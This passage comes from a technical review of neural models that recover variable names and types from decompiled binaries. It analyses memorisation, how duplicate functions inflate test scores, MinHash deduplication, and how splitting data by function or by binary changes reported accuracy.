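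Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. Performance on new text got worse as the data set approached that capacity and improved quickly once the data set exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalise.

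The same explanation probably doesn't fit DIRE's curve, because a rough calculation for DIRTY suggests that these models were far below their capacity to memorise. DIRTY chooses from 48,888 types, so storing one type takes at most 15.6 bits. Pal and colleagues counted 717,554 distinct functions in its training set. If each has five variables, the median in DIRE's data, storing all the types would take at most about 56 million bits. DIRTY has 167 million parameters, which at 3.6 bits each could hold about 600 million bits.

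So DIRTY could in principle have memorised every answer in its training set using less than a tenth of its capacity. Even so, it got 56.4% of types right in unseen functions, and 48.0% when trained on only a fifth of the data. Always guessing the most common type for a variable's size gets 23.8% right, so some of this accuracy takes little skill, but the rest still shows a good deal of generalisation in a model with plenty of room to memorise. The capacity estimate would have to be ten times too high to change this conclusion. It may be off by less than that, since the figure of 3.6 bits comes from a different kind of model, trained for far longer on random strings.

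*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) tested the capacity account directly on small transformers. The models learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock. Song and Ye trained them on half of the possible problems and tested them on the other half. If spare capacity led to memorisation, any model with room for all the training answers should have memorised them first. Many of the smaller models with enough room instead learned to solve new problems without delay.

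Speed was a better predictor of delayed generalisation than capacity. Song and Ye measured how many passes a model needed to learn division, and how many it needed to memorise an equal number of random answers. Small models learned the rule faster than they could memorise. Memorising sped up as models grew, and generalisation was delayed once memorising became faster than learning the rule. The model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which the delay began, although the delay began in models about a third smaller. More data slowed memorisation, and for the largest problem sets no model size showed a delay in every run.

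These results may not carry over to variable naming, which lacks the exact rule that modular division has. They do suggest that DIRTY could generalise, even with capacity to spare, because learning that a loop counter is usually an `int` may be quicker than memorising hundreds of thousands of functions one by one. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, show a similar difference in speed. According to the review *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), they learn the general structure of their data and memorise individual examples on separate timescales, and the number of passes needed for memorisation is predicted to grow with the data set. Longer training can lead a diffusion model from generalising to memorising, the reverse of the order in grokking.

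### Is "shift" the right word?

People sometimes describe a learning curve as a shift from memorisation to generalisation. Taken literally, a shift means that a model trained on more data relies less on memory, even for its training examples. Its accuracy on those examples should then fall towards its accuracy on new ones.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which text diffusion models had to restore corrupted passages. As the training set grew, the models restored a smaller share of their training passages, until they did about equally well on passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary language models. Models with very small training sets could complete every training passage word for word from its first 32 tokens. With enough data, the success rate on training passages fell almost exactly to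 the rate on new ones, so the remaining successes were due to generalisation.

In DIRE's published curve, by contrast, accuracy on seen functions rises from 40.0% to 85.5% as training data grows, and with all the data it is still 50 points above accuracy on unseen ones. Repetition may be part of the reason, since it makes functions easier to memorise. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from their text, whereas many functions appeared several times in each pass over DIRE's training data.

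The share of DIRE's correct names that were in unseen functions rose from about 4% with 1% of the training data to about 11% with all of it, based on the seen share of 77.6%. But this share would rise even if DIRE relied on memory as heavily as ever in the functions it had seen.

The evidence therefore doesn't justify the word "shift". DIRE, DIRTY and VarBERT all generalised better with more data, but the curves don't show whether they also memorised less. If the labels were kept fixed across sample sizes, DIRE's accuracy on the functions that really were in its 1% sample is unknown. It may have been close to 100%, in which case the 85.5% at full size would be a fall, and the first sign of a real shift. Anyone with the saved predictions could find out by searching each sample for the test functions and relabelling them, without retraining any models.

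## Which names does a model get right in unseen functions?

DIRE's 35.3% accuracy on unseen functions is an average over names it almost always misses and names it usually gets right. Dramko and colleagues listed DIRE's five most frequent answers for each of four names that developers had used in unseen functions.

| Developer's name | DIRE's answers |
|---|---|
| `len` | `len` 60%, `n` 6%, `size` 5%, `length` 1%, `l` 1% |
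| `value` | `value` 28%, `data` 7%, `val` 3%, `name` 3%, `key` 2% |
| `new_node` | `node` 48%, `child` 31%, `treea` 0.3%, `tree` 0.3%, `root` 0.3% |
| `bytes_read` | `size` 38%, `bytes_read` 13%, `len` 13%, `cmd_code` 13%, `read` 13% |

DIRE does best on short, common names. It predicted `new_node` correctly at most 0.3% of the time, and a share that small implies that nearly 300 or more variables had that name. The 13% for `bytes_read` is weak evidence of better performance, because all the percentages in that row are close to multiples of one eighth. There may have been only eight variables with that name, of which DIRE named one correctly.

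Many of the wrong answers would still help a reader. An analyst who sees `node` learns what kind of thing the variable holds and misses only that it is new. `cmd_code` is simply wrong for a count of bytes, but exact match scores both names as zero.

Dramko and colleagues give two reasons why long names are harder. DIRE can get any piece of a name wrong, so a longer name has more chances for error. If it had an 80% chance of getting each piece correct, it would get 80% of one-piece names, 64% of two-piece names and 51% of three-piece names right. Long names are also rarer, so the model has fewer examples to learn from.

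Accuracy also varies with the kind of program. In a later experiment, the same researchers trained DIRE on code from several fields and tested it on each field separately. Its accuracy on unseen functions ranged from 16.6% for graphics programs to 43.9% for embedded software, which runs inside devices.

### A clue that DIRE never received

Sometimes a model gets a name wrong because its input lacks the necessary information. One example in the DIRE papers is `f_open`, which opens a file in one of two ways, depending on its third argument. The developer named this argument `is_private`, but DIRE named it `create`.

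The code does contain a clue to the name the developer chose. When the argument is set, the function opens the file with the permission code 384, which is 600 in octal, the Unix setting that lets only the file's owner read or write it. But DIRE replaces every constant with a placeholder for its type, so it never received the number 384, and more training data would not have restored the clue.

DIRE did better on the first argument. When used alone, its token-reading network predicted `file` and its graph network predicted `fname`. The full model predicted `filename`, which is the name the developer chose.

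### The pull towards common names

A model can learn exactly how often developers use each name and still never produce the rarer ones. Suppose developers call a kind of variable `len` in 50% of cases, `size` in 30% and `bytes_read` in 20%. A model that always outputs `len` is right 50% of the time, while one that varies its output in the same proportions as the developers is right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). To maximise exact match, a model should therefore output the most common name every time, which means it never outputs `size` or `bytes_read`.

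Dramko and colleagues measured this narrowing with Shannon entropy, which expresses the variety of a collection of names in bits:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the fraction of variables that have a given name, and the sum runs over all the names. The entropy is zero if every variable has the same name and highest when all the names are equally common.

If developers call eight variables `len` (four times), `size` (twice), `count` (once) and `bytes_read` (once), the names have an entropy of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. If a model gets every `len` and `size` right but answers `len` for the other two, its output has six variables called `len` and two called `size`, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. The model gets six of the eight names right, but its output has 0.94 bits less entropy, a loss of more than half the variety in the developers' names.

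### Popular code and code without stars

Dramko and colleagues applied this measure to their comparison of popular GitHub projects with projects that have no stars. The entropies help to explain the accuracies discussed earlier.

| Training data | Test data | Entropy of developers' names | Entropy of predicted names | Loss | Accuracy on unseen functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Popular | 11.49 | 10.47 | 1.02 | 33.6% |
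| Popular | No stars | 10.78 | 9.70 | 1.09 | 36.6% |
| No stars | No stars | 10.78 | 10.05 | 0.74 | 39.6% |
| No stars | Popular | 11.49 | 9.63 | 1.86 | 15.6% |

The variable names developers chose in popular code have an entropy of 11.49 bits, equivalent to about 2,900 equally common names. The model trained on projects without stars gave the same variables less varied names, equivalent to only about 800 equally common ones. This combination of training and test code also had by far the lowest accuracy on unseen functions.

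These figures fit the researchers' view that variety makes popular code better training data. They also tested whether names in popular code are better in other ways. They found almost no difference in length, in the use of word fragments common among developers, or in the share of each name made up of English words and standard abbreviations. This makes variety the more likely explanation, though popular projects may differ from others in ways these measures don't capture.

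They attribute the narrowing to training. But some of it would happen even with perfect training, as the example with `len` and `bytes_read` shows, because DIRE looks for the most probable name instead of varying its answers.

Another measure, VarCLR, scores how similar two names are in meaning, with identical names scoring 100. On unseen functions, the model trained on code without stars averages 73.4 on similar code and 62.2 on popular code. The average is lower on popular code mainly because the model gets far more names wrong there. Its wrong names alone average about 56 on similar code and 55 on popular code, so by this measure they are almost equally close to the developers' names.

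### Can entropy predict accuracy?

Dramko and colleagues plotted overall accuracy against entropy loss and fitted a straight line:

overall accuracy = 97.06 − 35.99 × entropy loss

The line accounts for 93% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.932). The researchers suggest that a similar calculation might one day predict how well a model will do on a test set without training it.

The fit rests on four points, one for each row of the table. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure to predict here, because the seen share ranges from 30.0% to 80.3% across the four tests, and a line based on the seen share alone fits the overall scores slightly better (r² = 0.95). Entropy loss also depends partly on the seen share, since a model that has memorised a function reproduces its rare names along with the common ones. The overall scores therefore cannot show whether a loss of variety makes a model less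 accurate.

Accuracy on unseen functions is a fairer test, and entropy loss does well on it, with an r² of about 0.96 against 0.60 for the seen share. But this result depends heavily on one model, which scored 15.6%. Without it, the r² for entropy loss drops to 0.56, based on three points. The idea is plausible, but testing it properly would require a few dozen combinations of training and test data.

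### Names that never occur in the training data

Rare names are hard to predict, and models with a closed vocabulary, such as VarBERT, can only produce names from a fixed list. VarBERT's list includes the 50,000 most frequent of about 3.6 million different names in the source code used for its first stage of training. Pal and colleagues also add frequent names from the decompiled training functions.

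They chose this design because models that assemble names from pieces sometimes repeat the same piece, and they saw predictions such as `fire_fire_fire_fire_fire_fire`. Chen and colleagues tried a similar piece-by-piece approach for types, because DIRTY can predict only types that occur in its training data. They split structure types into pieces that the model could recombine, but in early experiments this made it slower and less accurate overall.

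GenNM builds its names from pieces. Xu and colleagues found that more than half the names in their training data occur only once, while 0.1% occur over a thousand times. In their test set, 16% of variables have names that never occur in the training data. However, 95% of the rare names consist of pieces that occur often.

A model that can assemble a new name must also rank it above a common one. In the training data, `buffer` is the first argument of `memset`, a function that fills a block of memory, more than 500 times, and `packet` only 25 times. VarBERT therefore chose `buffer` for a variable that the developer had called `packet`. But Xu and colleagues found that a model gave the name `buffer` to only 19 of 719 variables used in this way (2.6%), compared with 0.14% of other variables.

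GenNM has an extra stage of training to counter this pull:

1. Run the partly trained model on functions from its training set and collect 20 answers for each.
2. Find cases where one answer is much closer to the developer's name than another.
3. Train the model to make the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable.

The loss, the quantity that this training reduces, is:

loss = −log σ(β[log(*P*(better) ÷ *P*₀(better)) − log(*P*(worse) ÷ *P*₀(worse))])

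*P* is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and *P*₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the model favours the better answer more than the frozen copy did. Once that preference is strong, further training on the same pair changes little, which keeps the model from moving too far from the frozen copy.

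The "better" name is one of the model's own answers and may differ from the developer's. Using the developers' names instead lowered the score from 36.2% to 34.7%. Xu and colleagues think some of those names were too different from anything the model had learned to produce.

GenNM also uses information from neighbouring functions. It first names the variables in each function separately, then runs again on each function with the names from its callers and the functions it calls. In the example with `packet`, the function passes two unnamed variables to another function that computes a checksum. GenNM named the checksum function's parameters `ip_hdr` and `ip_hdrlen` from that function's code, which helped it give the caller's variables the same names. Finally, GenNM compares the candidate names for each variable with the names of variables that share its data, and keeps the most consistent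 candidate.

### How well does GenNM do on new names?

Xu and colleagues compared GenNM with VarBERT and with ReSym, an earlier system that also generates names with a language model but trains the model on one function at a time.

| Developer's name in training data | VarBERT | ReSym | GenNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |
| 1 to 10 times | 13.5% | 20.4% | 27.1% |
| All variables | 29.8% | 31.7% | 41.2% |

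These percentages measure precision rather than exact-match accuracy. Precision is the share of a predicted name's pieces that match a piece of the developer's name in meaning. For example, VarBERT predicted `duk_len` for a variable the developer had named `ip_hdrlen`. The piece `len` is right and `duk`, which comes from an unrelated program, is wrong, so the precision is 50%. Partial matches like this let VarBERT score 8.5% on names it may be unable to produce.

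GenNM's 22.8% is a clear improvement, but on average more than three quarters of each predicted name was wrong. Most of its overall lead came from names that occurred in the training data. New names belong to 16% of the variables, so GenNM's 14.3-point lead over VarBERT on them contributes only about 2.3 points to its overall lead of 11.4. Against ReSym, new names contribute about 0.9 of 9.5 points.

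The closed vocabulary therefore limits VarBERT but is probably not its main problem. If 16% of names were outside the vocabulary, a model could still get 84% exactly right, and VarBERT scores far below that in its own tests. It often ranks a wrong name above the right one, even when the right one is in its vocabulary. With functions divided at random, the developer's name was its first prediction for 54.4% of variables and among its first five for 66.8%, so for about one variable in eight the right name ranked second to fifth.

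### Which design changes help most?

Several experiments changed one part of a system and measured the effect on new code.

| Change | Measure | Unseen functions | All test functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory layout added to DIRTY | Types, exact match | 49.9% → 56.4% | 72.2% → 75.8% |
| VarBERT trained on source code first | Names, exact match | 39.8% → 54.4% | The same, as all are unseen |
| Text strings and subject labels added to DIRE's token-reading network | Names, exact match | 28.9% → 33.9% | 51.3% → 57.6% |
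| GenNM built on a model with 34 billion parameters instead of 2 billion | Names, precision of pieces | 29.7% → 35.9% (unseen projects) | 33.7% → 37.1% |

Training on source code gave the largest gain, in two stages. Pal and colleagues first hid random parts of the code and trained VarBERT to fill them in, which raised its accuracy on names from 39.8% to 50.0%. They then hid only the variable names, which raised accuracy to 54.4%. About 70% of the gain therefore came from the first stage, which wasn't specific to names. The test set contains only unseen functions, so the experiment cannot show whether this training helps more with new code than with familiar code.

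DIRTY's memory-layout component, which mainly helps with unseen functions, improves only its predictions of types. Chen and colleagues switch the component off when DIRTY predicts names, because they found no benefit in early experiments. The effect on types can be large. For example, one structure in the test data holds two decimal numbers and takes up 16 bytes. In unseen functions, DIRTY identified this structure 78.7% of the time with the layout information and 5.9% of the time without it. Without the layout information, its most common answer was `double`, the type of a single decimal number, which takes up half the space.

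Dramko and colleagues told the model which field a program belonged to, such as networking or graphics, and left the program's text strings in the input instead of replacing them with placeholders. The 23% improvement in their abstract compares the changed token-reading network with the original version of the full DIRE. Compared with the same token-reading network without these changes, at the same vocabulary size, the improvement averages 12% over seven fields.

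In all seven fields, accuracy rose more on the whole test set than on unseen functions, so it must have risen most on seen functions. A likely reason is that error messages and other strings make familiar functions easy to recognise. In a separate test set of programs with no subject label, accuracy rose more on unseen functions. The change therefore helps with new code, but the overall score exaggerates how much.

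The larger version of GenNM improved by 6.2 points on programs from unseen projects, against 1.0 on programs from projects in the training data. Larger models may generalise better, but there are other possible explanations. Xu and colleagues lacked the computing power to adjust all the parameters of the largest model, so they tuned it in a more limited way, which may have left it less able to memorise project-specific names. The larger model may also have read more of the test projects' source code before this training. A version with 7 billion parameters did no better on unseen projects than the one with 2 billion, so results do not improve steadily with size.

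### Results from 2025 and 2026

The conference version of the GenNM paper appeared in 2025. Its headline scores depend heavily on how the researchers divided the data.

| Data set | Split unit | VarBERT | ReSym | GenNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt version of DIRTY's | Binary | 27.2% | 30.2% | 35.8% |
| Filtered version of VarBERT's | Binary | 29.8% | 31.7% | 41.2% |
| Sample of VarBERT's | Function | 50.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |

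These figures again give the precision of the pieces. GenNM leads in every row, but dividing the data by function instead of by binary adds about 20 points to each system's score on VarBERT's data, which is more than GenNM's lead over either of the other systems. Xu and colleagues treat the split by binary as their main test, because functions from one program can share clues to each other's names.

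They also asked GPT-4, without special training, to name the variables in 1,000 functions. It scored 31.4%, compared with 42.7% for GenNM. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence of how GenNM compares with the general-purpose models of late 2026.

These results don't show that GenNM is the best system today. In *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, Abusabha and Hwang (2026) list it with ReSym among the methods that draw on wider program context, but they also point out that decompilation research lacks standard benchmarks. Won and colleagues built REBENCH in 2026 to test language models on names and types under the same conditions. Without a common test, we cannot rank a score of 62.4% from one paper against 54.4% from another, even when both come from unseen functions, because the first includes credit for parts of names and the second counts only exact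 matches.

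## When do two functions count as the same?

Only an exact match counts as seen, so changing one line of a training function makes it unseen, although a model might still name its variables by recalling the earlier version. Suppose a fifth of the variables in DIRE's unseen functions were in such near-duplicates, and DIRE named them as accurately as it names variables in seen functions. Its accuracy on the rest would then be about 23%, well below the published 35.3%. The fifth is only an illustration, but an unknown part of the unseen score depends on how similar two functions must be to count as the same.

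### Four types of clone

Researchers who study copied code call similar pieces of code clones and usually sort them into four types.

| Type | How the two copies differ | After compiling and decompiling |
|---|---|---|
| I | Layout and comments | Usually identical |
| II | Also names, types or constants | Usually identical if only variable names differ |
| III | Also added, deleted or changed statements | Different |
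| IV | Different code with the same behaviour | Usually different |

Compiling removes many of the differences between type I and type II clones. It can even make a type IV pair identical, as with the `for` and `while` loops that compile to the same instructions. But two compilers can turn one source function into different machine code. A count of duplicates therefore depends on whether researchers compare source code or decompiled code.

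### How the concern arose

Lopes and colleagues had found large numbers of near-identical files on GitHub. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured how such files affect test scores, and went on to help develop DIRE. The study distinguishes duplicates within the training set, within the test set and across the two. Duplicates across the two sets let a model recall an answer, while those within the test set make the same answer count several times. The measured score is then a weighted average:

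measured score = (1 − *d*) × score on distinct files + *d* × score on the extra copies

Here *d* is the fraction of files that are extra copies. In ten public data sets it ranged from 4.7% to 68.7%, although their creators had already tried to remove exact copies.

In one experiment, JSNice, a tool that predicts variable names in JavaScript, named 55.0% of variables correctly when the test set included near-duplicates of training files, and 34.4% when it didn't. In a test of code completion, duplicates raised a small neural network's accuracy from 49.1% to 55.1% over all tokens, but from 8.6% to 17.7% on identifiers, the names in the code. Names are rare and hard to guess, so a model gains more from having seen them before. Allamanis also found that larger versions of this network benefited more from duplicates. A comparison on data with duplicates can therefore favour a larger model because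 it can memorise more, even if it generalises no better.

### Repeats in the DIRE and DIRTY data

Pal and colleagues counted the exact duplicates in both data sets. A repeat in this table is any copy beyond the first.

| | DIRE's data | DIRTY's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training functions | 1,011,054 | 1,668,544 |
| Repeats among them | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Test functions | 124,179 | 203,876 |
| Test functions also in the training set | 79.9% | 65.5% |
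| Distinct test functions | 70,392 | 139,098 |
| Distinct test functions also in the training set | 65.8% | 51.7% |

The last row shows why it isn't enough to remove repeats within the training and test sets separately. Two thirds of DIRE's test functions would still be in its training set.

This matters for the cleaned-up versions of the two data sets on which Pal and colleagues retrained the older models. They write that they removed duplicates from each set "individually", but also that their evaluation uses only data with no functions shared between training and test sets. The scores support the second statement. If two thirds of the test functions had still been in the training set, DIRE should have scored roughly 68%, based on its earlier accuracy on seen and unseen functions, but it scored 38.29%.

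Repeated functions also appear to be smaller than average. In DIRTY's data, seen functions make up 65.5% of the test functions but contain only about 58% of the variables, so they have about a quarter fewer variables each than unseen ones. Small functions are also the most likely to match by chance. In REBENCH, Won and colleagues drop very short functions, such as those with fewer than ten lines of decompiled code. This avoids accidental matches, but the scores then apply only to longer functions.

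### Why hashing binaries missed the copies

To remove identical binaries, Lacomis and colleagues computed a hash of each one, a short value that changes if any byte of the file changes. But the debug information in these binaries includes the path of the source file. If two people upload the same project to GitHub, the resulting binaries can therefore have the same instructions but different hashes.

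Pal and colleagues think this is how so many copies of the same projects survived, such as those among the 379 "linux" repositories in DIRTY's project list.

A single remaining copy of a test function is often enough to put that function in the training set. DIRE put 80% of its binaries in the training set, so if a test function has one copy in another binary, there is about an 80% chance that the model trained on it. With two copies in separate binaries, the chance rises to 96%.

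### Comparing functions instead of files

Pal and colleagues deduplicated their own data set, VarCorpus, function by function. They removed line breaks, white space and comments added by the decompiler, hashed each function, and kept one function for each hash. This finds copies wherever they occur, including library functions in otherwise unrelated programs.

Comparing hashes may still miss some duplicates in VarCorpus. A decompiler gives unnamed functions names based on their addresses, such as `sub_D057`, and the same function usually has a different address in another program. If these names stay in the code, copies of a function that calls an unnamed function will usually have different hashes in different programs. Pal and colleagues don't list replacing these names among their clean-up steps, so VarCorpus may contain duplicates even though its official count is zero.

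MinHash is a more tolerant method that looks for similar text:

1. Split each document into overlapping runs of tokens, often five at a time.
2. Apply many different hash functions to every run, and keep the smallest value that each hash function produces.
3. Compare two documents by counting how many of these smallest values they share.

The fraction of shared values estimates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in either. The estimate works because each run is equally likely to have the smallest hash value, and the two documents share that value only if the run occurs in both. An index then finds documents that share many values, so the program doesn't have to compare every pair.

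Chopra describes two common settings for detecting duplicates. The Stack, a large collection of code for training language models, first counted two files as duplicates if their similarity, measured on single tokens, was above 0.85. Later versions compared runs of five tokens, using 256 hash functions and a similarity threshold of 0.7.

### One function and three variants

This decompiled function counts how often a character occurs in a string. The developer might have called the string `s`, the character `c` and the counter `n`.

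```c
int f(char *a1, char a2)
{
  int v1 = 0;
  while (*a1)
  {
    if (*a1 == a2)
      ++v1;
    ++a1;
  }
  return v1;
}
```

Suppose that other projects contain three variants. The first has a bug: it says `while (a1)` without the asterisk, so the loop doesn't stop at the end of the string. The second converts each character to lower case before comparing it, with `tolower(*a1) == a2`. The third gives the same results as the original but calls itself instead of using a loop:

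```c
int f(char *a1, char a2)
{
  if (!*a1)
    return 0;
  return (*a1 == a2) + f(a1 + 1, a2);
}
```

The original has 40 tokens, counting every symbol, and so 36 runs of five consecutive tokens. The last column of the table uses a different measure, taken from the tool that Allamanis released and based only on names and constants.

| Variant | Exact hash | Runs of five tokens in common | Names and constants in common |
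|---|---|---|---|
| Missing asterisk | Different | 31 of 40 (0.78) | 5 of 5 (1.00) |
| Lower case | Different | 30 of 45 (0.67) | 5 of 6 (0.83) |
| No loop | Different | 9 of 61 (0.15) | 4 of 6 (0.67) |

An exact hash treats all three variants as new functions. MinHash with a threshold of 0.7 catches the missing asterisk but not the lower-case version, and with a threshold of 0.85 it catches neither. Allamanis's tool has a threshold of 0.8 for this measure, so it would match the first two variants. (They also pass its second check, which counts repeated names separately. In practice the tool ignores anything with fewer than 20 identifiers, including this function.)

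These verdicts depend on estimation error and, even more, on function length. With 256 hash functions, the estimated similarity is typically off by about 0.03, so the lower-case variant could fall on either side of 0.7. Removing one asterisk cuts the similarity to 0.78 here, but would leave it at about 0.98 in a function ten times as long. A fixed threshold therefore misses more edited copies among short functions, which are also repeated most often.

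The threshold matters less for whole source files, which are longer, but it still makes a difference. Chopra ran MinHash on every past version of every file in 36 C repositories. In the median repository, the full history contained 12 times as much text as the current code. Exact matching removed almost none of this text. MinHash cut it to 1.3 times the size of the current code at a threshold of 0.7, and to 2.1 times at 0.85.

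### Removing whole repositories

Researchers can also look for duplicate projects before they compare functions. For their study of popular and unpopular code, Dramko and colleagues excluded repositories on a published list of known duplicates, removed identical binaries, and then grouped the remaining repositories by the binaries they shared. They merged two groups if the shared binaries made up more than 50% of either one, then used only one repository from each group.

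They chose the 50% threshold by hand. At every 5% step they sampled ten groups and checked two repositories from each, looking for matching names, README files or folders. They took the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the pairs were real duplicates. With only ten pairs per step, nine correct is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The check also covered only repositories that the method had grouped together, so it couldn't measure how many duplicates the method had missed.

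The cleaning probably missed many duplicates. In the experiments on the cleaned data, 71.4% of the test variables in popular code and 80.3% in code without stars were still in functions seen in training, compared with 77.6% in DIRE's original data. One likely reason is that the grouping relied on hashes of whole binaries, which have the weaknesses already described. Another is that many projects share some files without being copies of each other.

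In *Idioms*, Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2025) used MinHash instead, treating all the C files in a repository as one document. This catches different versions of a project, which exact matching would miss. They also removed object files whose functions appeared in another binary from the same repository, because a project that builds completely yields each function at least twice, once in an object file and once in the finished program.

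Comparing whole repositories cannot detect a small library copied into two large projects. Suppose two projects share 10,000 runs of tokens from a library and have 90,000 and 40,000 other runs of their own. Their similarity is 10,000 ÷ 140,000, or about 0.07, so both projects stay in the data and every library function appears twice.

### Should near-duplicates be removed?

Pal and colleagues tried Allamanis's tool on their decompiled functions, but it often treated functions that differed in their asterisks or ampersands as duplicates and removed good training examples. In C, an asterisk before a pointer means the value it points to, and an ampersand before a variable means its address, so adding or removing either symbol can change what a function does. Pal and colleagues therefore kept to exact hashes and left a better similarity measure to future research.

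Part of the problem is this particular tool, which ignores asterisks and ampersands, so the variant with the missing asterisk scores a perfect 1.00. Allamanis checked 200 matched pairs by hand and found no mistakes, but those were whole files of JavaScript and Java, which don't have C's pointer operators. Whole files also contain many distinctive names. If a decompiled function still has its placeholder names, most of its identifiers are the same `a1` and `v1` that appear everywhere else, which are little help in telling whether two functions are related. The tool also counts A and C as a match whenever A matches B and B matches C, so a few weak matches can link functions that have little in common.

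The argument about meaning is weaker for a test set than for a training set. The function without the asterisk behaves differently from the original, but its developer would probably still have called the variables `s`, `c` and `n`. A model that has memorised the original can therefore name them all correctly without generalising. Researchers choosing test functions need to know whether a training function reveals the variable names, even if the two functions behave differently.

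For training data, Pal and colleagues have a better case. Allamanis also notes that small variations may help a model learn, and suggests giving each copy less weight instead of deleting it. If a file has five copies, each would count for a fifth.

Near-duplicates can reasonably stay in the training set, but they should not inflate the test score. Deleting them from the test set would prevent this, but it would leave unusually original code, on which a model may do worse than on typical new programs. A better way is to keep every test function and report accuracy by each one's similarity to the closest training function. If DIRE's accuracy on unseen functions falls steadily as similarity falls, near-duplicates account for part of the 35.3%.

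Comparing DIRE's roughly 25,000 unseen test functions with the 327,240 distinct training functions is manageable. It takes about 8 billion comparisons, and Allamanis's tool made about 6 billion, between much longer files, in five hours on one machine.

Comparing text will not reliably find type IV clones. Measures of meaning can find some of them, and *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) uses one alongside a measure of text. These clones may matter more as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) argues that documents with the same meaning but different wording increasingly act as duplicates in the training of more capable models.

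### Overlap between separate packages

Splitting the data by software package, keeping each package's binaries together, doesn't remove the need to check for duplicates. In *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) split the data of an earlier system, Callee, this way and still found 15.9% of the labelled functions in both the training and test sets. The figure for the data of another system, CupidCall, was 13.6%. These systems predict where a program will go next when it works out the destination as it runs, rather than predicting names. But they also learn from stripped binaries, and libraries and copied code cause the same overlap.

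To find the duplicates, Liu and colleagues made a structural fingerprint of each function by hashing the list of its machine instruction names, such as `mov` and `call`, without the registers, addresses and constants. Two copies of a function in different programs can therefore match even if the functions they call have different addresses. Those address differences can prevent a match when decompiled text is hashed instead.

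The fingerprint can also match unrelated functions. One function might return a structure's length and another its height, using the same instructions and differing only in the memory position they read. A model would have to name the two results differently. Some of the 15.9% may be such false matches, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 79.9% and 65.5% for exact copies in the DIRE and DIRTY data.

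The overlap still affected the results. Callee's F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of true destinations it finds, fell from the published 94.6% to 90.9% when Liu and colleagues separated the packages and removed the duplicates. In their own data, built from Arch Linux packages and also split by package, the overlap ranged from 1.2% to 15.3% depending on the kind of jump or call, and they removed the overlapping functions from the test set. Researchers working on name recovery could use the same fingerprint to clean a test set, where a false match would remove only one function unnecessarily.

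## Should the data be split by function, by binary or by project?

Even after researchers remove every duplicate, a test function can closely resemble functions in the training set, because the same people wrote other functions for the same program. Pal and colleagues measured how much this helps a model. On Hex-Rays output without repeated functions or compiler optimisation, VarBERT named 54.01% of variables correctly when they split the data by function, and 44.80% when they kept all the functions of a binary on the same side of the split.

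### What do functions from one program share?

In a split by function, each function is assigned to the training or test set independently of the others. If 80% go into training, a test function from a program with 100 functions will have about 79 of the program's other functions in the training set. A variable name in the test function has an 80% chance of also being in the training set if it occurs in one other function of the program, and a 99.8% chance if it occurs in four others.

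One function in the paper by Pal and colleagues, `grecs_print_value`, prepares a structure, `clos`, and passes it to a second function along with `val` and `flags`. In the stripped program, the call becomes `sub_D057(a1, a2, v3)`. The name `clos` is presumably short for "closure", which is part of the name of the structure's type. A model trained on the project's other functions may have learned that the project uses this abbreviation, but any other model has little basis for predicting `clos` rather than something like `ctx`.

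Sibling functions also share data types. In *Idioms*, Dramko and colleagues point out that a single function usually uses only some of a structure's fields. The structures in their data have 17.6 fields on average, counting those of nested structures. A model that has trained on sibling functions can fill in fields that the test function never uses, which it could not recover from that function's code alone.

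### VarBERT under both splits

Pal and colleagues compared the two splits for two decompilers and four levels of compiler optimisation, from O0 (none) to O3 (the most aggressive).

| Optimisation | Hex-Rays, by function | Hex-Rays, by binary | Loss | Ghidra, by function | Ghidra, by binary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | 54.0% | 44.8% | 9.2 | 60.1% | 46.1% | 14.0 |
| O1 | 53.5% | 42.6% | 11.0 | 58.5% | 42.9% | 15.6 |
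| O2 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 12.0 | 54.5% | 40.5% | 14.0 |
| O3 | 56.0% | 40.7% | 15.3 | 54.7% | 40.1% | 14.6 |

The choice of split can change a paper's conclusions as well as its scores. Pal and colleagues were surprised that optimisation caused no significant drop in accuracy, and took this as evidence that VarBERT suits real-world programs, which are usually optimised. For Hex-Rays, that finding holds only when the data is split by function. When it is split by binary, accuracy falls from 44.8% to 40.7%, though optimisation may not be the cause, since the optimised data sets are also much smaller.

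### Are missing names to blame?

Pal and colleagues attribute the loss to names that occur only in the test set, which VarBERT cannot predict because it chooses from a fixed list. They expect a larger data set to help.

Their own results support the second point. They trained VarBERT on a subset of about 400,000 unoptimised functions, roughly 15% of the full set. Splitting by binary lowered the score by 13.5 points on this subset, compared with 9.2 on the full set. With only about 150,000 functions, compiled for ARM processors, the drop was 19.3 points. So more data narrows the gap, but this would be true under almost any explanation, because a larger collection supplies new uses of familiar names as well as new names.

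The first point, the fixed list of names, explains much less of the loss. GenNM and ReSym build names from pieces instead, yet in the tests by Xu and colleagues they lost about 20 points each, roughly the same as VarBERT.

We can also estimate how much the missing names cost VarBERT in that experiment. They belong to 16% of the test variables, and VarBERT scores 8.5% on them and 29.8% overall. Its score on the remaining variables, *x*, is therefore:

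0.16 × 8.5 + 0.84*x* = 29.8

*x* ≈ 33.9%

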